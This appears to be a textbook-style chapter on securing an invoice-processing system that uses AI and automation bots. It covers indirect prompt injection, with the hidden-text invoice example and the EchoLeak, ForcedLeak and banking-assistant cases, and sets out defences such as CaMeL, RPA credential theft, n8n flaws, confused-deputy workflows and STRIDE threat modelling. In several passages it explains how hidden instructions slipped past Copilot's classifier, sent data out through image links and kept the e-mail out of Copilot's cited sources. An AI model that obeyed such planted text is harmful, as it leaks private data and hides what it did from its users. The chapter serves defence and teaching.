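### Instructions and data in one text

A language model writes its answer one token at a time. For each token tₖ it computes a probability from everything that comes before:

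P(tₖ | s, e, r, t₁, …, tₖ₋₁)

Here s is the company's system prompt, e is the supplier's e-mail, r is any record the application has looked up, and t₁ to tₖ₋₁ are the tokens the model has already written. The application can put markers between these parts, and vendors train models to give the system prompt priority. But the markers are tokens too, and the priority is only a learned tendency, so a sentence in e or r can still affect the answer as much as a sentence in s.

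Early work on prompt injection assumed that the attacker was the person typing. Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023), in *Not what you've signed up for*, introduced indirect prompt injection and demonstrated it on Microsoft's Bing Chat and on test applications built with GPT-4. Bing Chat could read the web page a user had open, and hidden text on the page was enough to influence it. They also foresaw e-mail attacks on assistants that can read private data and send messages, including instructions that copy themselves into outgoing mail and spread like a worm.

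An injected instruction works because the model reads the page correctly, whereas a perturbed scan works by making the model misread it. The attacker writes the instruction in ordinary language and needs no gradients. Greshake and colleagues point out that this takes less skill and money than other attacks on models. It can also do more damage, because a language model can produce any text, including a request to use one of its tools, while a misled text classifier can only return a wrong account code from its list.

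### An invoice with a hidden request

Suppose a dishonest supplier wants to know what the company pays his competitor.

1. He e-mails a PDF invoice for goods he has really delivered. Below the total, in white letters on a white background, he asks whoever answers questions about this invoice to include the competitor's recent payments.
2. The vision component copies the digital text of the PDF, white letters included. It extracts the amount, date and bank account, and the application files the full text with the invoice.
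3. The text classifier and the fraud model process the invoice as usual. The extra words may shift the classifier's score slightly, but neither model can act on a request. The bot enters the invoice for payment in 30 days.
4. A week later the supplier asks by e-mail when he will get his money. The application looks up the invoice and gives the language model the system prompt, the question and the invoice text.
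5. The model writes a normal answer or, if the hidden sentence has its effect, asks for a lookup of the competitor's payments.
6. The application runs the lookup or refuses it. If it runs the lookup, the result becomes part of the model's input, and the model can put the competitor's payments in its reply.

The supplier could have put the request in his e-mail instead. But a filter that checks only incoming e-mails would miss the sentence in step 4, because by then the invoice text comes from the company's own database.

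If the company used a general-purpose multimodal model to read invoices, the attack could succeed as early as step 2. The attacker could hide an instruction in the invoice for the model to report a different bank account from the one on the page.

### What the model is told and what it is permitted to do

The company can use the system prompt to tell the model to discuss only the sender's own invoices, which makes the wrong request in step 5 less likely. Permissions take effect in step 6, where ordinary software decides whether to carry out the request. The wording of the invoice does not affect that decision.

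| Injected request | If the model goes along with it | Limit outside the model |
|---|---|---|
| Reveal a competitor's payments | It asks for the competitor's records | The lookup returns only the verified sender's records |
| Send the answer to another address | It names a new recipient | The application replies only to the address on file |
| Release a payment | Nothing happens | The model has no payment function |
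| Change a bank account | It opens a ticket for the accounts team | A clerk calls the supplier on a known number |
| Give a false payment date | The supplier gets wrong information | Software inserts the date from the accounting system |

The lookup is safe only if the application takes the supplier's identity from its own records. If the model can fill in the supplier number, an instruction in the invoice can change it.

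In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C recommends a rule that came out of a public discussion between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista. When a model processes text from some party, its privileges should drop to those of that party. For example, if an unknown sender may not look up payments, a model reading that sender's e-mail may not either. If the input contains text from two suppliers, it seems safest to give the model only the permissions both suppliers have. The drawback is that a model reading mail from strangers can do little except give out public information.

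Refused requests are also useful evidence. David C expects attackers to need several attempts to get an instruction right, so failed tool calls may reveal them early. In the example, a lookup of the wrong supplier should never occur in normal work, so the company could investigate every one.

### EchoLeak in Microsoft 365 Copilot

Microsoft 365 Copilot is an assistant built into Outlook, Word, Teams and other office programs. When an employee asks it a question, it searches the mailbox, files and chats she can access and adds what it finds to a language model's input. In January 2025 researchers at Aim Security discovered that an outsider could steal some of this data by sending her an e-mail. They named the flaw EchoLeak. Its official number is CVE-2025-32711, and INCIBE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025) rates it critical, at 9.3 out of 10.

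*Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability* (Ravia, 2025) is the discoverers' own account of the vulnerability. Microsoft had a classifier meant to keep injected instructions away from the model. The researchers phrased their instructions as a request to the human recipient and never mentioned an AI, so the classifier let the e-mail through. They also made the e-mail long and gave it headings on many office topics, such as leave and training new staff, so that Copilot would retrieve some part of it for many questions. In the e-mail, they asked the model for the most sensitive information in its input and for an image whose web address contained that information.

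Copilot removed links to outside websites from its answers, but not those written in an alternative notation. An employee's browser loads images automatically, and its request for this image would carry the data. The browser accepted images only from approved domains, but one of these hosted a Microsoft Teams service that fetched content from any address it received, so Teams passed the data on to the attacker's server. The researchers also asked the "recipient" never to refer to the e-mail, and Copilot did not list it as a source.

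The researchers call the attack "zero-click" because the employee did not have to open the e-mail or click on anything, but she did have to ask Copilot a question that brought up the e-mail. *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked* (Goldman, 2025) describes Copilot as scanning e-mails in the background, but in Ravia's account Copilot retrieves them in response to a user's question. The attacker could get whatever was in the model's input at that moment, such as the chat history and the documents Copilot had just retrieved, but not every file the employee could open.

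Aim reported the flaw to Microsoft soon after finding it. According to Goldman, Microsoft tried to fix it in April and discovered related problems in May. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) dates the final fix to May. Microsoft made the fix on its own servers, so customers had nothing to install. The flaw became public on 11 June. A Microsoft spokesperson told Goldman that the company had dealt with it "before our customers were impacted". According to heise online's *Critical vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot shows risk of AI agents*, Microsoft says that nobody had exploited it. Aim's co-founder Adir Gruss told Cybersecurity Dive there was no evidence of attacks on customers. Customers cannot easily check these statements because the service runs on Microsoft's computers.

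The known EchoLeak attack was a demonstration by researchers, so Reddy and Gujral overstate it when they call it the first known case in which someone weaponised prompt injection to steal data from a production system. *Trust No AI* (2024) describes a similar, earlier attack on the same product, Copilot, using a flaw from February 2024. A phishing e-mail made Copilot collect data from the user's inbox and hide it in a link, which the user had to click. Microsoft fixed the flaw that July.

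### Customer records and bank transfers

Such attacks exploit systems that have access to private data, read text from outsiders and can send data out, a combination the software developer Simon Willison (2025) calls the "lethal trifecta".

Salesforce's Agentforce, a platform for agents that work with customer records, had all three. The Hacker News (2025) says that Noma Security discovered a flaw in it, ForcedLeak, and reported it on 28 July 2025. The flaw affected companies that used Web-to-Lead, a feature that turns entries in a public web form into records of potential customers. An attacker could put instructions in the form's description field, and they would remain in the database until an agent read the record. Infosecurity Magazine's *Critical Vulnerability in Salesforce AgentForce Exposed* says that Salesforce restricted the agents to trusted web addresses and secured an expired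 domain that attackers could have used. Both measures block the data from being sent out, but they do not stop an agent from following an instruction in a form.

The invoice company would have the same problem with a registration form for new suppliers. A stranger could fill in the form, and the text could reach the language model months later, when an employee asks it to summarise new suppliers.

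Positive Security's *Banking AI XSS* describes a test of a bank's AI assistant that could add payees from an uploaded document. The researchers made a PDF invoice with hidden white text. When a customer uploaded it and asked the assistant to add the payee, the injected instructions asked the assistant to repeat the payee's strange "name" in full, which helped get code from the PDF into its answer. The bank's web page ran the code, which took over the customer's logged-in session. The attack required cross-site scripting, an ordinary web flaw in which a site treats text as part of its own program. The bank could have prevented the takeover by displaying the model's answer as plain text, even if the model still followed the instructions.

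### Why the comparison with SQL injection misleads

Vassilev and colleagues compare prompt injection with SQL injection, as many security specialists do. David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), argued in December 2025 that the comparison is dangerous because it suggests the wrong remedy.

Programmers prevent SQL injection with parameterised queries. The program sends the database a command containing a placeholder and supplies the text from the web form separately. The database then treats that text as a value, whatever it contains.

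Parameterised queries prevent SQL injection because a database handles commands and values differently. A language model has no such distinction, since it only predicts the next token from the text so far. Filters, training and markers are all attempts to add the distinction afterwards. David C therefore thinks it quite possible that nobody will ever prevent prompt injection as completely as SQL injection, though he doesn't claim to have proved this.

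He prefers to call the model an "inherently confusable deputy". In a confused deputy attack, someone with few rights tricks a program with more rights into acting on their behalf. Developers can usually fix such a program, but he considers the confusion a permanent property of language models. Developers should therefore work out what an attacker could do with direct access to the model's tools and limit that. If the remaining risk is too high, the task may be unsuitable for a language model.

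The comparison still explains the cause well, because in both attacks a system treats data as an instruction. Official records also use the older category. GCVE, a vulnerability database, lists EchoLeak under "Injection", which it defines as a failure to neutralise special elements in output. That definition covers the links Copilot failed to remove, but not the e-mail's polite request in ordinary words.

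### Filters and markers

An input filter checks each document for injected instructions before the language model receives it. This is hard for the invoice company because honest suppliers' e-mails are full of requests, such as "please send the remittance advice to our new office". Blocking every request would stop the model from doing its work, but a filter that blocks only suspicious phrases would miss the polite wording used in EchoLeak. David C warns against lists of forbidden phrases because an attacker can reword an instruction endlessly.

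Debenedetti and colleagues measured the trade-off in *AgentDojo* (2024), a test of 97 tasks in simulated e-mail, banking, travel and chat applications. They added a detector to an agent based on GPT-4o. The detector stopped most attacks but also blocked so much harmless text that the agent completed far fewer tasks.

Marking is less disruptive. The application changes how outside text looks, for instance by putting a special character between the words, and states in the system prompt that text in this form contains no instructions. Hines and colleagues at Microsoft reported large gains from this in *Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks With Spotlighting* (2024).

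Willison argues that stopping 99% of attacks is a failing grade in security, because an attacker will look for the remaining 1%. He thinks the easiest fix is to remove the agent's means of sending data out. For the supplier-query model, this means allowing no images or outside links in its replies, which the company would hardly miss. But if the attacker is the supplier who receives the reply, the reply itself can still carry data out.

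### Training the model to ignore instructions in data

A developer can also train a model on texts that contain injected instructions. *SecAlign* (2024) uses pairs of answers to the same input, one that does the original task and one that follows the injected instruction. Training makes the first more likely and the second less likely. This method does not require a separate filter, and the model can still read suspicious documents.

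The invoice company cannot do this itself, because its vendor trains and hosts the model, and it has no guarantee that the defense will work. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) compares prompt injection to adversarial images, a problem researchers have not solved after more than a decade. Attackers who adapt their wording to a particular filter or trained model tend to succeed much more often than the published rates suggest.

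### Designs that separate reading from acting

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues accept that an attacker may fool the model, but they still try to make the whole system safe. Their rule is that once a model has taken in untrusted text, that text must not be able to trigger a harmful action. They describe six designs and assess their security and usefulness qualitatively.

The *action selector* is the most restrictive. The model chooses from a fixed list of actions and never receives the results, so a document retrieved by one of those actions cannot influence it. The model also can't handle requests the developers did not foresee.

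In *plan-then-execute*, the model fixes its list of actions before it reads any untrusted data, much as a parameterised query fixes the command before the value arrives. If an employee asks an assistant to send today's calendar to her boss, a malicious calendar entry can't add another recipient, but it can still change the text of the message. The design suits employees' requests better than suppliers' e-mails, because the model would have to base its plan on the supplier's e-mail, which is untrusted.

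In the *map-reduce* design, a separate model reads each file. One example in the paper is an agent that searches a folder for this month's invoices and e-mails them to the accounts department. In a simple version, one malicious file could contain instructions for the agent to collect other documents and send them to the attacker. In the map-reduce version, the model reading each file may only answer yes or no to whether it is an invoice. A malicious file can still be sent to the accounts department, but it cannot affect any other file.

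The *dual LLM* design uses a privileged model, which plans and calls tools, and a quarantined model, which reads untrusted text and has no tools. If the task is to reply to an address in a letter, the quarantined model extracts the address and ordinary software stores it under a name such as VAR1. The privileged model can then have the software send a message to VAR1 without seeing what VAR1 contains. An attacker may still control the address, so the message may go to the wrong person.

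*Context minimisation* removes text that the model no longer needs. A customer might ask a car dealer's chatbot for a price and add an instruction to grant a large discount. The system turns the question into a database query, then deletes the customer's message before the model writes its answer from the query's results.

The sixth design, *code-then-execute*, has the privileged model write a short program for the whole task. CaMeL, from Google and ETH Zurich, is the best-known example and adds a record of where each value came from. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) describes it as a policy layer that checks each tool call against the origin of the data. In the invoice system, a bank account number might be labelled "from a supplier's PDF", and the payment function might accept only values labelled "from the supplier record". The payment would then fail, however convincing the invoice's explanation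 for the new account was.

CaMeL's protection depends on the quality of its policies, and someone has to write one for every tool. A false sentence in a summary may not violate any policy. *Operationalizing CaMeL* also criticises CaMeL's use of a restricted form of Python, because features such as exceptions make it hard to guarantee where information can flow.

The following figures come from different tests, so they cannot be used to rank the defences. The CaMeL figures come from *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti et al., 2025), which used the AgentDojo tasks.

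| Defence | Success of injected instructions | Effect on normal work |
|---|---|---|
| Detector in *AgentDojo* | About 8%, down from roughly half | Completed tasks fell from 69% to 41% |
| Marking, as tested by Hines and colleagues | Below 2%, down from over 50% | Minimal |
| Training with *SecAlign* | Below 10% | Little change |
| CaMeL | Policies block forbidden tool calls by design | 77% of tasks completed, against 84% without it |

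CaMeL's loss of seven percentage points means that the agent fails about one in twelve of the tasks it could otherwise complete. Marking and training appear to reduce performance less, but they only lower the chance that an attack succeeds.

The invoice company can use a simpler design because most suppliers ask the same thing. Suppose 800 of 1,000 queries a month are about payment dates. For these, the model can act as an action selector and choose "payment date". Ordinary software then finds the sender's invoice, puts the date into a standard reply and sends it to the address on file. The model never reads the invoice, so the hidden sentence has no effect. A malicious e-mail can still make the model choose the wrong action, but at worst the supplier on file gets an unrequested standard reply. Clerks would have to answer the other 200 queries.

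## How is an automation bot hijacked?

The invoice bot follows fixed steps, so no one can persuade it to make a payment, whereas a hidden sentence might mislead a language model. But anyone who controls the bot's login or instructions can control what it does. An attacker can steal its credentials, exploit a flaw in the platform that runs it, or build hostile automations with the company's own tools. If a workflow answers requests from outside, sending a request may be enough.

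### Stolen and exposed credentials

A bot that logs into other systems needs a password, key or token, and an attacker can steal any copy of it. A developer may have written an invoice bot's password into its script, and other copies may be in a backup or an old e-mail. Anyone who finds one may be able to use it from their own computer, and the accounting system will record their payments as the bot's. Many employees' accounts are protected by a code sent to a phone, but this is little use for a bot because nobody is present to enter the code when it logs in.

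Sometimes the RPA platform itself exposes the credentials. On 18 June 2022 IBM published two bulletins about its Robotic Process Automation product. In one, IBM (2022) warned that a privileged user could obtain credentials for Azure bots (Azure is Microsoft's cloud service). In the other, IBM (2022) reported that the product poorly protected the credentials of users created by bulk upload. Version 21.0.3 fixed both flaws, and neither bulletin mentions an attack.

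IBM gave the flaws base scores of only 4.4 and 5.3 on CVSS, the standard ten-point severity scale, partly because an attacker would already need a login. But a base score does not account for what an attacker could do with the stolen credentials. The 4.4 would be the same whether the bot could read a price list or release payments, and IBM leaves customers to judge the effect on their own systems. At the invoice company, a flaw like the first could let an administrator of the RPA platform, who is not authorized to make payments, release them under the bot's name.

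Cloud services often let an application act on a user's account with a token instead of a password. Under OAuth, a common standard, the service issues the token once the user gives permission, and the application presents it with its requests. Help Net Security's *The modern attack chain* (2026), an opinion piece, describes breaches at two software companies, Vercel and Composio, that began with stolen tokens. The attackers used the tokens to read e-mail and files, where they could find passwords for other systems. The piece warns that such tokens survive a password reset and do not expire, though lifetimes differ between services. An administrator has to revoke the token itself but may not know it exists. The thief may also have taken it from a supplier's computers, where the company has no logs to check.

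Attackers now collect such credentials in bulk. According to Biometric Update's *Google warns AI agents are automating credential theft at unprecedented scale*, one attacker used a coding chatbot and a group of AI agents to plan, build and run a campaign in less than six hours, and obtained thousands of credentials. On a separate criminal server, Google's researchers found more than 23,800 secrets, including API keys, the passwords that programs use with online services. The worm that infected UiPath packages in May 2026 also searched developers' computers for credentials.

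In another case reported by Biometric Update, an attacker found an exposed control page for an agent at METR, an AI research organisation, and got the agent to reveal the key for its model provider. He used the key for about three weeks and consumed credits that METR valued at about $600,000, or nearly $29,000 a day. A daily spending limit on the key would have reduced the damage even if nobody had noticed the theft sooner.

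### A flaw in the platform

An attacker who breaks into the orchestrator can reach many bots at once. In n8n, the automation platform from the first section, users can add short pieces of JavaScript, called expressions, to a workflow, for instance to insert a supplier's name into a standard e-mail. When the workflow runs, the server should evaluate them in a sandbox, an environment that keeps them from reaching the rest of the server, but until December 2025 the sandbox had a flaw. NIST lists it as CVE-2025-68613 and warns that a logged-in user could run any code with the privileges of the n8n process.

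According to SC Media's *CISA adds n8n RCE flaw to list of known exploited vulnerabilities* (2026), an attacker needed only permission to create or edit a workflow. If the invoice company had run its bot on n8n, a trainee who looked after the workflow for birthday greetings could have obtained the payment bot's credentials, because n8n encrypts all credentials with one key. Limits on her n8n permissions would not have stopped her, because her code would have run outside the part of the program that enforces them. n8n rated the flaw's severity 9.9 out of 10, and NIST rated it 8.8.

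n8n published the fix on 19 December 2025. The first report of attacks came from Lefton (2026), in *Zerobot Malware Targets n8n Automation Platform*. His team at the internet company Akamai saw them in mid-January on honeypots, which are decoy computers set up to attract attackers. They came from the operators of Zerobot, a network of hijacked devices built with malware that usually infects routers and cameras. Attempts against decoys show that criminals were looking for vulnerable n8n servers, but not that any company lost its credentials.

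On 11 March 2026 the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) added the flaw to its catalogue of vulnerabilities that attackers are known to exploit. Federal agencies had until 25 March to deal with it. CISA gave no details of the attacks, so their scale is unknown.

Requiring a login offered limited protection. Intel 471's *CVE-2025-68613* (2026) points out that attackers can guess passwords, try ones stolen elsewhere, or register an account on servers that allow it. They can also use a second flaw, nicknamed Ni8mare, to get in without a login. A ready-made module for a popular attack tool lowered the skill needed to carry out the attack.

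The number of servers at risk is less certain than most reports suggest. The Hacker News (2026) gives more than 24,700 unpatched systems exposed to the internet in early February, citing the Shadowserver Foundation, which scans for vulnerable machines. SC Media gives Shadowserver's count as 24,607 on 5 February, but heise online's *n8n* (2026) says that this figure refers to servers vulnerable to Ni8mare. Heise's reading is plausible because an earlier Shadowserver count of almost 60,000, reported in TechRadar's *Thousands of n8n instances under threat from top security issue*, was also for Ni8mare.

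The confusion probably makes little difference to the total. n8n fixed Ni8mare in version 1.121.0 and CVE-2025-68613 in versions 1.120.4 and 1.121.1, so most servers that lacked one fix would have lacked the other. Intel 471 found 71,537 n8n servers exposed in March, but that figure isn't comparable because it includes patched servers. None of these figures measures how many servers attackers broke into.

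In February, Cyware (2026) reported another flaw, CVE-2026-25049, that bypassed the protections n8n had added in its December update to fix the first. In a government alert of 6 February, *Critical Vulnerability in n8n Platform* (2026), CSA Singapore told users to update again. A company that had installed the December update on the day it was released was therefore exposed to a known flaw seven weeks later. Researchers at Pillar Security then found a further weakness in the same part of the software.

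For companies that cannot update immediately, NIST suggests letting only fully trusted users edit workflows and restricting the server's operating-system privileges and network access. These measures reduce the risk but do not remove it. For instance, if the server can connect only to the systems its workflows need, an attacker can't easily download malware to it but can still misuse the accounting system.

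### The company's own automation tools

An attacker who takes over an employee's account may not need to install anything, because many office packages include a tool for building automations. Microsoft's tool is Power Automate, formerly Microsoft Flow. An employee might use it to save every invoice that arrives by e-mail to a shared folder, and the attacker could use the same steps to copy the invoices to their own storage.

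Microsoft's *…And Then There Were Six*, a 2020 report by the company's incident response team, describes an early case. Attackers tried common passwords against a large multinational until they obtained an administrator's login for Office 365. They then used the multinational's own legal and compliance tools to search mailboxes for more credentials and for information about certain markets, and used Flow to automate the theft of the results.

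The attackers had access for 243 days. The company first tried to secure the account itself and then hired an outside firm, whose investigation lasted more than seven months. When Microsoft's team arrived, it found five other groups of attackers in the network. The company had not set up the recommended logging, which would have given it a better chance of noticing the unusual searches and automations. The attackers got in with a stolen password, not through a flaw in Flow, and could have copied the same e-mails by hand, though more slowly.

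In 2022 Michael Bargury, co-founder of the security firm Zenity, showed that an attacker could use Power Automate to control a Windows computer remotely. According to WIRED, the attacker starts with access to the computer and registers it with his own Microsoft cloud account. Power Automate then runs the attacker's automations as it would run the company's. Bargury's demonstrations included delivering ransomware and stealing authentication tokens.

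Microsoft objected that nobody could use the technique from outside to break into a fully updated machine with antivirus protection. A spokesperson told WIRED that the technique relied on a computer already compromised or open to another attack, such as tricking an employee. This is correct, and Bargury's research starts from the same assumption.

His finding concerns what an attacker can do after breaking into a computer, when many attackers need a way to keep control of it without being noticed. With this method, the program that carries out the commands comes from Microsoft and has its digital signature, and the commands arrive through Microsoft's own service. Antivirus software that looks for unfamiliar programs would therefore have less to find, although WIRED does not report a test against particular products.

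About seven months after Bargury's talk, Microsoft tightened the rules for registering computers. According to Zenity, from version 2.24 ordinary users cannot register a machine with an outside account if the machine is already registered or belongs to the company's domain. Users with local administrator rights can still get round this, so the remaining risk depends largely on how many employees have those rights. Zenity, which sells security for this kind of software, advises companies to remove these rights, which they can do without buying anything.

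There is little evidence that criminals use Power Automate in this way. In *Complexity and Visibility Gaps in Power Automate*, a report from the security company Trend Micro, Hilt, Kropotov and colleagues (2025) write that there are "already cases" of attackers using it to stay in Office 365 and quietly remove data, but also that they have not observed current attacks, partly because such attacks are hard to see. Both statements can be true if the cases are old or were reported by other investigators, as the 2020 incident was, but the report does not identify them.

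They did observe criminal demand for Power Automate. Criminals who trade in stolen company accounts use automatic checking tools that show which accounts include it, and posts on a forum linked to ransomware groups discuss it. This is good evidence of interest but gives little indication of how often anyone has used Power Automate in an attack.

The lack of observed attacks is not very reassuring either. Hilt and colleagues found that the owner of a Teams channel cannot see whether an automation is copying the channel's messages elsewhere. Central administrators can probably see that an automation ran and who triggered it. Microsoft also logs when users create, edit or delete automations, but many security teams do not collect all these records.

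A company can reduce the risk by disabling the desktop version where nobody needs it and by blocking automations that connect business data to private e-mail or storage. Power Automate also adds a line to the header of each e-mail it sends. The invoice company could use this line to hold any automated message from the accounts mailbox unless an administrator has approved the automation that sent it.

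### An ordinary request

In September 2026, researchers at the security firm Noma described "workflow identity hijacking", in which an AI workflow gives away data without a stolen password or a malicious instruction. In an example from IT Brew's *What is workflow identity hijacking?*, a company's public support address feeds a workflow that can read internal e-mail. A stranger writes to the address and asks for information from the finance director's latest message. The model interprets the request correctly, the workflow has permission to read the mailbox, and the stranger gets an answer. Noma reported a weakness of this kind in Google Workflows and says Google has confirmed a fix.

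This request gets the model to do its normal job for the wrong person, whereas an injected instruction changes what the model does. A filter for suspicious wording is unlikely to help because the same request would be harmless from the finance director. In *Backdoor Discovered in AI Workflows, Security Leaders Discuss* (Alger, 2026), Bradley Smith of the security company BeyondTrust calls this kind of attack the confused-deputy problem, known since 1988.

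Norm Hardy, who named the problem that year, described a compiler, a program that translates source code into a form a computer can run. The compiler had permission to write to a system folder because it kept usage statistics there. Users could tell it where to save debugging information, and one user gave the name of the billing file in that folder. The user had no permission to change the file, but the compiler used its own permission and overwrote the billing records.

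The mistake is easy to state. Let P(w) be the set of actions that workflow w may carry out, and P(r) the set that requester r may ask for. A confused deputy carries out action a whenever

a ∈ P(w)

when the correct condition is

a ∈ P(w) ∩ P(r)

Reading the finance director's mail is in P(w) but not in a stranger's P(r), so the second test would refuse the request.

The second test works only if the company knows who r is. Sasi Levi, who led the research at Noma, suggests that the workflow check the sender's address and drop any e-mail from outside the organisation. This suits an assistant for employees if the mail server verifies the address, which a sender can forge. But the invoice company's suppliers are all outsiders, so the rule would block every genuine query. It would also let a trainee inside the company ask for the finance director's mail. Levi's other recommendation, an explicit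 authorisation check between the model's output and any sensitive action, is more widely useful.

Suppose the company adds a workflow that updates supplier records, including bank details, from e-mails. A thief writes in a real supplier's name: "We have changed banks. Please use the account below for future invoices." Suppliers often send such messages, and the workflow has permission to edit the record, so it makes the change. The payment for the supplier's next genuine invoice then goes to the thief. The fraud model may flag the new account, but it is safer to have the workflow prepare the change and let a clerk decide whether to approve it.

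A bot can also act on a command because it trusts the bot that posted it. The Hacker News' *Google Deletes 3 ADK AI Workflows After Malicious GitHub Issue* (2026) describes a demonstration by Pillar Security on the public code project for Google's Agent Development Kit. Anyone could report a problem there, and one AI agent analysed each report and posted a comment under the name adk-bot. A second agent had more rights and could change code. It accepted commands only from the project's owner, members and collaborators, and adk-bot counted as a collaborator.

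The researchers wrote a report with injected instructions that made the first agent post the command for the second. The second workflow checked who posted the command but not who had caused it to be posted. This let the researchers run their own code and take the bot's access token. Google removed the workflows. The demonstration is not evidence that criminals used the same method.

The invoice company could make the same mistake if its supplier-query model opened tickets as "accounts-bot" and a payment workflow treated every ticket from that login as approved by the accounts team. Pillar recommends separate bot identities and an approval step that outside text cannot trigger. A clerk's confirmation in the accounting system would be one such step if no bot had permission to give it.

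### What each control stops

| Control | Stops | Leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Separate identity for each bot | A thief with the query model's login from releasing payments | Misuse of the rights that login does have |
| Credential vault | Theft of passwords from scripts, files and backups | Theft by someone who controls the orchestrator |
| Segregation of duties | One login from changing a supplier's account, posting an invoice and paying it | Collusion, or a second step that approves everything |
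| Call-back on changed bank details | A thief from diverting a real supplier's payments | Invoices from a fake supplier who uses his own account from the start |
| Logging | Nothing directly, but it can shorten an attack | Anything that happens before someone reads the log |
| Payment cap | Losses above the cap | Theft below it |

Separate identities also make it easier to respond to an attack. If five bots share one service account, the company must stop all five to shut out an attacker, whereas with separate accounts it can revoke one and keep the rest running. According to Help Net Security's *Google mandates MCP or CLI access for Workspace AI agents* (2026), Google requires outside agents that connect to its office applications to use their own identities. They must also connect through Google's own tools, a rule it plans to enforce from 1 February 2027. These tools ask a user to confirm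 sensitive operations such as sending e-mail or making bulk edits. This helps if requests are rare, but a clerk who has to confirm 200 a day will probably stop reading them.

A vault is most useful when it also issues credentials that expire quickly, such as tokens that last an hour. Otherwise, an attacker who steals a password from an old backup may be able to use it for years.

The invoice company's bot both posts invoices and releases payments, so segregation of duties means giving these jobs to two bots with different logins. This helps only if the second bot checks each invoice itself. If it releases payment for every posted invoice with a low fraud score, a thief with the first bot's login can post a fake invoice and let the second bot pay it. The second bot should instead compare each invoice with the purchase order and the supplier record, which neither bot should be able to change.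 The two bots' credentials should also be stored on separate platforms, because a flaw like the one in n8n could otherwise expose both.

In a call-back check, a clerk phones the supplier before changing the supplier's bank details. NHIMG, a site about machine identities, recommends this even when the e-mail requesting the change looks authentic. The clerk must call the number already on record, since a thief could put his own number in the e-mail. A thief could also request a new phone number one week and a new bank account the next, so changes of phone number need a check too. If 40 suppliers a month change their bank details and each call takes ten minutes, the calls take less than seven hours a month.

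A confused deputy can go unnoticed in logs because its actions are authorised. In the support-inbox example, an ordinary log would show an approved workflow reading a mailbox it was allowed to read. Jeremy London of Keeper Security, quoted in Alger, recommends recording who made the request, which identity carried it out, what data it used and why the system allowed it. Many of the people quoted there work for companies that sell access controls, but this advice follows from the two conditions above.

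Some platforms keep part of this information. Elastic's *Workflow authorization* describes one field for the identity that triggered a workflow and another for the service account whose privileges it used. When an e-mail triggers the workflow, the first field might contain only the mail program's login, so the invoice company should also record the verified sender. The company should store the log where the bot's account cannot alter it.

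### How much a hijacked bot can steal

Suppose a thief has the login of the original bot, which can post invoices and release payments. He enters 200 false invoices for 4,900 euros each, which is only 2% of a normal month's number and keeps every payment below the limit for human approval. If the company compares its payments with orders and deliveries only once a month, he can take

200 × 4,900 = 980,000 euros

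before the reconciliation. Now suppose the company sets a daily cap of 20,000 euros and reviews the payments every five working days. The most he can take before a review is

5 × 20,000 = 100,000 euros

At 4,900 euros each, only four invoices fit under the cap each day, so he would get 98,000 euros unless he changed the amounts.

The cap and the review are each less effective without the other. If the cap were in place but reconciliation were only monthly, the thief could take 400,000 euros over 20 working days. If there were a review every five days but no cap, he could take 980,000 euros by releasing all 200 payments the day after a review.

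The company cannot apply this cap to all payments. It receives about 500 invoices per working day, so 20,000 euros would allow an average of 40 euros per invoice. The cap should cover a riskier group, such as payments to bank accounts added or changed in the last 90 days, and clerks would have to release any legitimate payments above the cap. This would not stop a dishonest supplier with an old account, so the company would also need to compare each supplier's total with the orders it placed with that supplier.

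The 100,000-euro limit also depends on the first review catching the fraud. If each review has only a 50% chance of catching it, the thief will take an average of 200,000 euros over two five-day periods. There is a one-in-eight chance that the first three reviews will all miss the fraud, by which time he will have taken 300,000 euros. Checking the payments against orders and delivery records should catch fraud more often than looking through a list of plausible invoices.

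Finally, the cap must be set where the thief cannot change it. If it is a line in the bot's script, anyone who takes over the orchestrator can delete it. The company could instead use a separate bank account, with a daily limit set at the bank, to pay suppliers whose account details are new or recently changed. The accounting system, not the bot, would have to decide which payments go through that account, and the bot should have no way to pay those suppliers from the main account.

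## How is threat modelling done for a system with AI components?

The invoice company cannot afford every control that might help, and some would cost more than the thefts they prevent. Threat modelling is a way to choose which controls to use. The people who run the system list what someone could attack, who could do it, how, and which control would stop them. They can do most of this on paper, as long as the group includes a clerk who knows how invoices get paid in practice.

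### Data flows, trust boundaries and assets

The work begins with a description of where data go. The invoice system has six main flows:

1. A supplier or a stranger e-mails an invoice, and the vision component turns it into text and fields.
2. The fields go to the classifier and the fraud model. The fraud model also uses the supplier record, any purchase order and the payment history.
3. Each invoice goes on to a clerk or to the bot, which gets its password from the orchestrator and writes to the accounting system.
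4. Clerks' corrections go back into the models through retraining.
5. A supplier's question goes to the language model with any records and policy passages, and an answer or a ticket comes out.
6. Model files, libraries and updates arrive from vendors and public registries.

Data cross trust boundaries at the mailbox, in front of the bot, at the retraining job, on any server that installs outside software, and at the screens where staff edit supplier records and bot scripts. The retraining boundary is easy to miss because data cross it only once a month and seem to come from the company's own clerks, although their corrections are based on suppliers' invoices. Flow 5 also carries data out of the company, because the vendor hosts the language model.

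The assets include the money in the bank account, the supplier records, the bot's credentials, each supplier's prices and the ability to pay on time. In a system with AI components, the assets also include the training data and the models' behaviour. If the fraud model stops flagging new bank accounts, the company has lost an asset, even though no file is missing and the server runs normally.

### What STRIDE covers

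Loren Kohnfelder and Praerit Garg devised STRIDE at Microsoft in 1999. It is a checklist of six kinds of threat, and a team goes through it for each flow and boundary.

| Kind of threat | What the attacker does | Example in the invoice system |
|---|---|---|
| Spoofing | Pretends to be someone else | A thief requests a bank change in a supplier's name |
| Tampering | Alters data or code without permission | An insider swaps the fraud model's file |
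| Repudiation | Denies an action that no record can prove | A clerk edits a supplier record under a shared login |
| Information disclosure | Obtains data he has no right to see | A supplier gets a competitor's payments from the language model |
| Denial of service | Keeps others from using the system | Someone sends thousands of huge files before a payment run |
| Elevation of privilege | Gains rights beyond his own | A trainee who edits one workflow runs code as the orchestrator |

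STRIDE suits bots and orchestrators because an attacker there usually breaks a rule that ordinary software could enforce. It is less helpful with training data. The supplier who poisons the fraud model with fifty genuine invoices sends them under his own name and with permission. A team could classify this as tampering, but only if someone on the team already knew that harmless invoices can corrupt a model.

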